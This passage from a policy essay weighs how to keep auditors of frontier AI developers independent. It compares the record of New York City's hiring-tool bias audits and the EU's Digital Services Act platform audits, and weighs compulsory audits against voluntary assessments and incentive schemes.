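A ban on fees tied to the audit's result is easy to write but does little to protect independence. Northmoor's auditor gets the same fee this year whatever it finds, but it knows that Northmoor will choose an auditor again next year, so it still has a reason to avoid findings that Northmoor would dislike.

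A pooled fee would make auditors more independent only if companies also lost the power to choose them. A state could charge every large developer a levy and pay the auditors from it, as the central fund did in Gujarat. But if a developer could still pick its auditor, audit firms would compete to please it. Having a regulator assign auditors addresses this directly, and California's AB 1 would introduce it. The regulator must itself be competent and free of industry influence, and it will have few qualified firms to assign.

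Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Frontier developers fit that description well. If a regulator appointed Northmoor's auditor for a fixed five years and Northmoor couldn't dismiss it, the auditor would have time to understand the company and little reason to please it until the last year. A ban on reappointment would remove most of the remaining incentive to please the company.

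Rotating auditors is a weak remedy on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same plant when auditors were inventing readings on a large scale. A firm that had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to win work at another. Only a handful of firms can audit frontier developers, so the same few would also keep returning.

The case for banning auditors from selling advice is stronger, because a ban removes a conflict of interest without reducing what the auditor knows. But the specialists who can test a safeguard are often the people a developer would like to hire to improve it, so a strict ban could force some of them to choose between auditing and advising. California's final rule against auditing one's own work is a sensible minimum. According to CalMatters, a broader clause also bars auditors from taking on an audit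 if a financial, business, employment or other tie could reasonably be thought to compromise their judgement.

If METR conducts a covered audit in California after 2028, somebody could invoke that clause and quote METR's own statement that relationships with companies affected its judgement calls. A less candid organisation with the same relationships would be harder to challenge. The state agency could prevent this imbalance by writing rules about such relationships, including free use of models, and requiring every registered auditor to disclose them.

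California's rules also let an auditor accept a job with the company the day after the audit ends. A one-year waiting period would reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, but it would also make audit work less attractive to people whom developers would pay far more. The audit firm might therefore have to pay them for the wait.

A right to publish is most useful to assessors who work by invitation. Krywko reports that under Amodei's proposal Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. This protects a report once it is written, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back may still write a milder one.

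Whistleblower protection helps when the other safeguards have failed. California bars registered audit firms from retaliating against employees who report misconduct, so a junior auditor whose boss has removed the flagship model from the report has some protection if they tell the state. Illinois protects people who work at the developer. Each state would do well to add the other's rule, since the person who knows about a suppressed finding could work at the audit firm or the developer.

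Back-checks are the most important omission from both states' laws. They work against any source of pressure on the auditor, as long as a second person can repeat the test, and they create a record of which auditors are accurate. Illinois could add them without changing who pays. A state official or a rival firm would redraw part of the sample of releases, resend some of the harmful requests, and publish how often the results matched. Gujarat introduced back-checks along with three other reforms, so nobody knows how well they would work alone, but an auditor who expects to be checked has less reason to describe the flagship as an isolated exception.

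## What mandatory audits have delivered so far

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due in 2028, but two older laws already make companies hire outside auditors. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, and the first reports came out in late 2024. The record of these two laws is the best available evidence of how companies, auditors and regulators behave when audits are mandatory, although neither law is about catastrophic risk.

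### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

Most of the audit is arithmetic. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the group's impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 100 of 250 in another. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

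US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool, though it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

A tool that selected 6 of 20 applicants in one group and 10 of 25 in the other would also have a ratio of 0.75, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. But it is far easier to measure than anything in Northmoor's promise about strict thresholds, so New York had a relatively simple audit to enforce.

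### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates; 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

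These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, an employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one. Each employer decides whether the law covers its use of a tool, and nobody outside can check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that the employer is breaking the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

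The reports that did appear looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect, with some evidence, that employers were more willing to publish good results. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

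Hiding a bad audit result can be cheaper for an employer than publishing it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Illinois may have a similar problem because its penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. A developer with a disastrous audit might prefer to pay that and withhold the report, although the Attorney General would then know it was breaking the law.

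### What was in the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every report they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The results looked worse than in the earlier sample, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one report often contains dozens of ratios.

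Missing data was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor had to leave those people out, which can change the ratio substantially. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants belonged to the first group but hadn't said so. If the tool rejected all 50, the first group's selection rate would be 60 of 250, or 24%, and its ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 44% and the ratio 1.10. The published ratio would be 0.75 in both cases.

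Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every unknown applicant came from the same group. They acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits contained hardly any evidence about the employer. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Four large companies posted reports on one vendor's tools, and the reports seemed to share underlying results.

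One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Seeing the word "passed" would leave a job seeker less well informed than seeing no report and staying suspicious.

### The auditors' side

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 for *Auditing Work*. They traced the trouble to the law binding employers rather than vendors. The vendor that built the tool usually holds the data, and vendors could refuse to share it or point to a nondisclosure agreement. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Illinois avoids this problem by placing the duty on the developer.

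The rules gave auditors little guidance on sampling. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no gender data and assumed that half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed people's race or gender from their names, which the rules forbid. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, similarly found that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

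Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. Many of their interviewees sold audits or related advice and would gain from stricter rules. But several described how easily people in their own trade could cheat, which was unlikely to help them sell audits. The interviewees also saw some benefits. One said that the audits had got clients to write down what their AI systems did and had led staff to think they should have a say in how the company used those systems.

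### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

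The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the city's procedures and made test calls to the public complaints line. Most of the calls did not reach the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, so it took little action.

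The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found minimal non-compliance, but the staff found 17 potential violations in the same companies, involving issues such as audit quality, the auditor's independence, and the data. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations. The review didn't include companies that had published nothing.

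The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought it lacked that power. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and more technical help. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Because job seekers can find out so little about an employer's software, waiting for complaints seems almost certain to miss most violations.

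There's no good evidence on whether the law has reduced discrimination. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools would help applicants only if the human recruiters who replaced them were fairer, and the law doesn't require anyone to check whether they are.

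### Europe's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for how online services handle illegal content, advertising, children's safety and other matters. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services by name, so a company can't decide for itself that it's exempt.

Article 37 makes each of them hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, the auditor has to reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, the higher grade. For each duty, the conclusion takes one of three forms:

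- **Positive:** the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has doubts about the benchmark.
- **Negative:** the company didn't comply.

The auditor can also report that it could not reach a conclusion. It gives an overall opinion on the service, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The company has a month to respond and may reject a recommendation if it explains why.

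KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the latest complete count, covers 23 services in the second round of audits. Nineteen got a negative overall opinion. Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because the Commission was still investigating them. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

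The 19 negative overall opinions out of 23 mostly reflect the rule that a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before, and 79% were positive, up from 72%. The rule's advantage over the Illinois test of whether a company "substantially complied" is that many minor successes can't hide one serious failure. But so many services fail that readers can learn little from the overall opinion about which are worst.

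Readers can't safely rank the services by their individual conclusions either. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second. Its conduct may have got worse, but stricter auditing could also explain the change. KPMG also found that reports described their testing methods inconsistently.

### Duties without a benchmark

Some duties under the Digital Services Act are specific. When someone reports illegal content, a service must tell them its decision without undue delay and explain how to challenge it. Other duties are as open as Northmoor's "strict enough". A service must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children, and reasonable measures to reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

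For many of these duties the platforms defined the benchmark themselves, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out. KPMG's figures for the second round show how the conclusions varied with the kind of duty:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Unable to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give authorities a point of contact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
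| Tell people promptly what happened to their report and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect children | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors failed services nearly five times as often for late or incomplete notices as for doing too little to reduce systemic risk. A likely explanation is that an auditor can prove a notice was late but has no agreed way to show that a platform should have done more about disinformation, though platforms may simply comply better with the duty to reduce risk. Auditors tended to pass companies on the vague duties and add comments. KPMG attributes the large number of comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" that these duties allow.

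If Illinois auditors behave the same way, they will report Northmoor's unsigned review as a deviation but make only a mild recommendation about its thresholds, which are the larger danger.

Audits can improve when auditors have a benchmark other than the company's own policy. In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on protecting children, and most companies now compare themselves with these, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its users, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, which shows that a company can receive a bad audit and carry on as before.

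Auditors had trouble with controls as well as benchmarks. At the retailer Zalando, the auditors never found the controls reliable enough to support a conclusion, so they also had to test individual cases. No service's controls over its recommendation algorithms were strong enough for the auditor to rely on alone. The audited services were mostly run by large, established companies in their second year of audits. Frontier developers are younger and change their products constantly, so they could easily do worse at first.

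### What regulators did with the reports

*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators spent the year after the first round searching the companies' reports for the most prominent and recurrent risks. This is a sensible use of the reports, but it produces an overview of the industry, not a case against a particular company.

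Enforcement has been mostly separate from the audits. By January 2026 the Commission had sent companies 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. It had closed three of the investigations, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. The fine was €120 million for X in December 2025, over its advertising records and misleading verification badges, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports. AliExpress has since had to pay €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. The Commission opened both cases before any platform had published an audit, so the audits can't have prompted them.

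Commission investigations also influenced some audits. Auditors of several social media services declined to reach a conclusion on a duty because the Commission was investigating it. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might contradict them within months, but it left the audits least informative about the regulator's main concerns.

X's audits show that a company can replace a critical auditor, which Illinois developers will also be free to do. In the first round FTI was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, and some of its findings concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, as DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts. In the second round X received no negative conclusion on any individual duty, according to KPMG. BDO's overall opinion was negative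 only because of the Commission's open investigations, and the fine followed within weeks. BDO wasn't necessarily wrong, because the Commission's case went back to 2023 and the audit covered a later period.

### Why the European duty reached more companies

Students in New York found audits at 18 of 391 employers, while 23 of the 25 services that had to be audited in Europe's second round of audits had published a report by December 2025. The sizes of the two groups explain part of the difference, since a regulator can keep track of 25 famous services much more easily than thousands of employers. Who decides which organizations are covered probably matters more. The European Commission decides based on a service's number of users, while employers in New York decide for themselves based on how much weight their recruiters give to a score.

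The Illinois law is closer to the European one. It sets numerical thresholds for revenue and computing, which only a handful of companies are likely to exceed. But outsiders can't readily check how much computing a company used in training, so a developer near the threshold might be able to exempt itself without anyone noticing. The state could prevent this by publishing a list of the developers it considers covered and asking any others with enough revenue to explain why they aren't covered.

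Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits that keeps old reports available. New York has no such collection, and employers there often replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. Illinois developers must send a redacted copy of the audit report to two state offices, so a public archive would cost the state very little.

### The case for making audits compulsory

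The best argument for a legal duty is that it covers companies that would never volunteer. Pornhub, for example, would hardly have invited FTI back after failing its first audit. A careful developer also has little to gain from proving that it keeps its promises if its rivals can refuse to be checked, and it may lose ground if safety work slows it down. A duty on everyone removes that disadvantage, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law. The law also serves their own interests, because both already deal with outside assessors and a rival that doesn't would have more work to do. Their self-interest doesn't make the argument for a legal duty any less sound.

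A legal duty also stops a company from quitting its audits when the findings are bad. Any participant in METR's 2026 exercise with four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. X could change its auditor but couldn't stop the audits, and anyone can read both auditors' reports and see how they differ.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing companies this large. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic frontier audit would cost up to $600,000, or 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. Cost is a stronger objection to New York's law, because many employers may each have to arrange an audit of the same product.

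### The case for leaving them voluntary

Trade associations such as NetChoice and CCIA opposed the Illinois mandate because there were no settled standards or established auditors. Their best evidence is Local Law 144. New York City required audits before it had settled what a good one was, and some auditors met the requirement with random numbers. A worthless audit gives false reassurance and uses up money and expertise that could have gone into finding real problems. That expertise is especially scarce in frontier AI. If the few people who can break a model's safeguards spend their time completing annual reports, the public could end up less safe.

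Voluntary assessments can also go deeper than mandatory audits. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating one difficult question, using the data to decide what to examine next, while an auditor under Local Law 144 only has to calculate the ratios. A company may also be more candid with assessors it invited than with an auditor whose report goes to a prosecutor.

Frontier models also change so quickly that an audit rule written for this year's tests may be out of date when it takes effect. New York passed its law in late 2021 and delayed it twice while the city wrote the rules, during which it changed the main formula for scoring tools from an average to a median. The EU's guidelines on children arrived after the first round of audits was over. By contrast, Anthropic and METR rewrote the terms of their arrangement within a few months.

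These are good reasons to keep a mandate narrow, but weaker reasons to have none. Much of what went wrong in New York happened because the law let employers decide whether they were covered and the regulator didn't check. A legislature can avoid both problems. In Europe, auditors found hundreds of specific things to correct, such as late notices and missing labels on advertisements, that companies could have fixed before the audit.

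Voluntary assessments aren't obviously better at avoiding merely formal compliance either. A developer can choose an easy question, invite a respected group to answer it and advertise the result. Voluntary assessments also don't produce comparable reports, since each company negotiates its own terms. Compulsory audits produce more comparable reports only if the rules are clear and someone checks the arithmetic. Under Local Law 144, the impact ratio can never exceed 1, because the denominator is always the rate for the most selected group. But Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits.

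Compulsory audits and voluntary assessments suit different claims. A compulsory audit is better for checking whether Northmoor's officer signed the reviews, because the answer is clear and a company with something to hide would never volunteer. At present, a good voluntary assessor would probably learn more about whether Northmoor's thresholds are strict enough than an auditor with a statutory checklist would. But a developer with a clean compulsory audit may see no reason to invite a voluntary assessor. A state could reduce that risk by requiring the audit report to list the questions the auditor didn't examine.

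### Optional audits with a reward

A government can also leave audits optional but give developers a reason to get them. An early version of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and anyone the model injured would have had to rebut that presumption.

That legal protection would have been valuable to developers worried about lawsuits, and it would have cost the state almost nothing. Developers might have improved their safeguards to qualify, and certifiers could have updated their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But the protection would have made it harder for injured people to win their cases, and they would have had no say in choosing the certifier. Developers would also have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one. And a certificate issued in March is poor evidence of care if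 the developer loosened a filter in June.

The final law offers a smaller reward, treating an audit only as relevant evidence. This is fairer because a court can give more weight to a thorough audit than to a superficial one. A legislature that wanted to offer more could restore the presumption but limit it to the claims the auditor had tested, and end it whenever the company significantly changed the model.

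In New York, publishing an honest audit can increase an employer's legal risk. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, to employers that publish. A narrow safe harbour might stop others from using a bad impact ratio in court if the employer published it promptly and fixed the tool within a set time. This would reward disclosure without excusing employers that kept using a biased tool.

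Lower insurance premiums are another possible reward for audited developers. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. This approach could work well for ordinary business losses, such as those from a faulty customer-service agent. It is less promising for catastrophes, because insurers have no past claims to base a price on, and the damage could exceed anything they would agree to cover.

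Customers can also insist on an audit before they buy. American businesses already do this with SOC 2 reports, and a government could do the same with the AI it buys. But customers mostly want to know about risks to themselves. A bank choosing a chatbot cares about its own data much more than about whether a stranger could use the same model to make a pathogen. Purchasing rules also do little about models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

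The weakness of all these rewards is that a company can forgo them. The developer with the poorest safeguards would be the least likely to ask for an audit, because it would have to spend the most to pass and would face the most embarrassment if it failed. Rewards are therefore better suited to encouraging work beyond a compulsory minimum than to replacing that minimum.

Outsiders will soon be able to compare mandatory audits and voluntary assessments of the same company, OpenAI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It had 159 million users in the EU, well over three times the threshold (Rijo 2026, *Explaining VLOSE*). OpenAI must therefore have the service audited every year under Article 37, and the first report will probably appear at about the time the first Illinois audits begin. The European audit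 will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of children, not whether OpenAI's models could help someone build a weapon. Readers will still be able to see whether the auditors OpenAI must hire or the evaluators it has invited find more to criticise.
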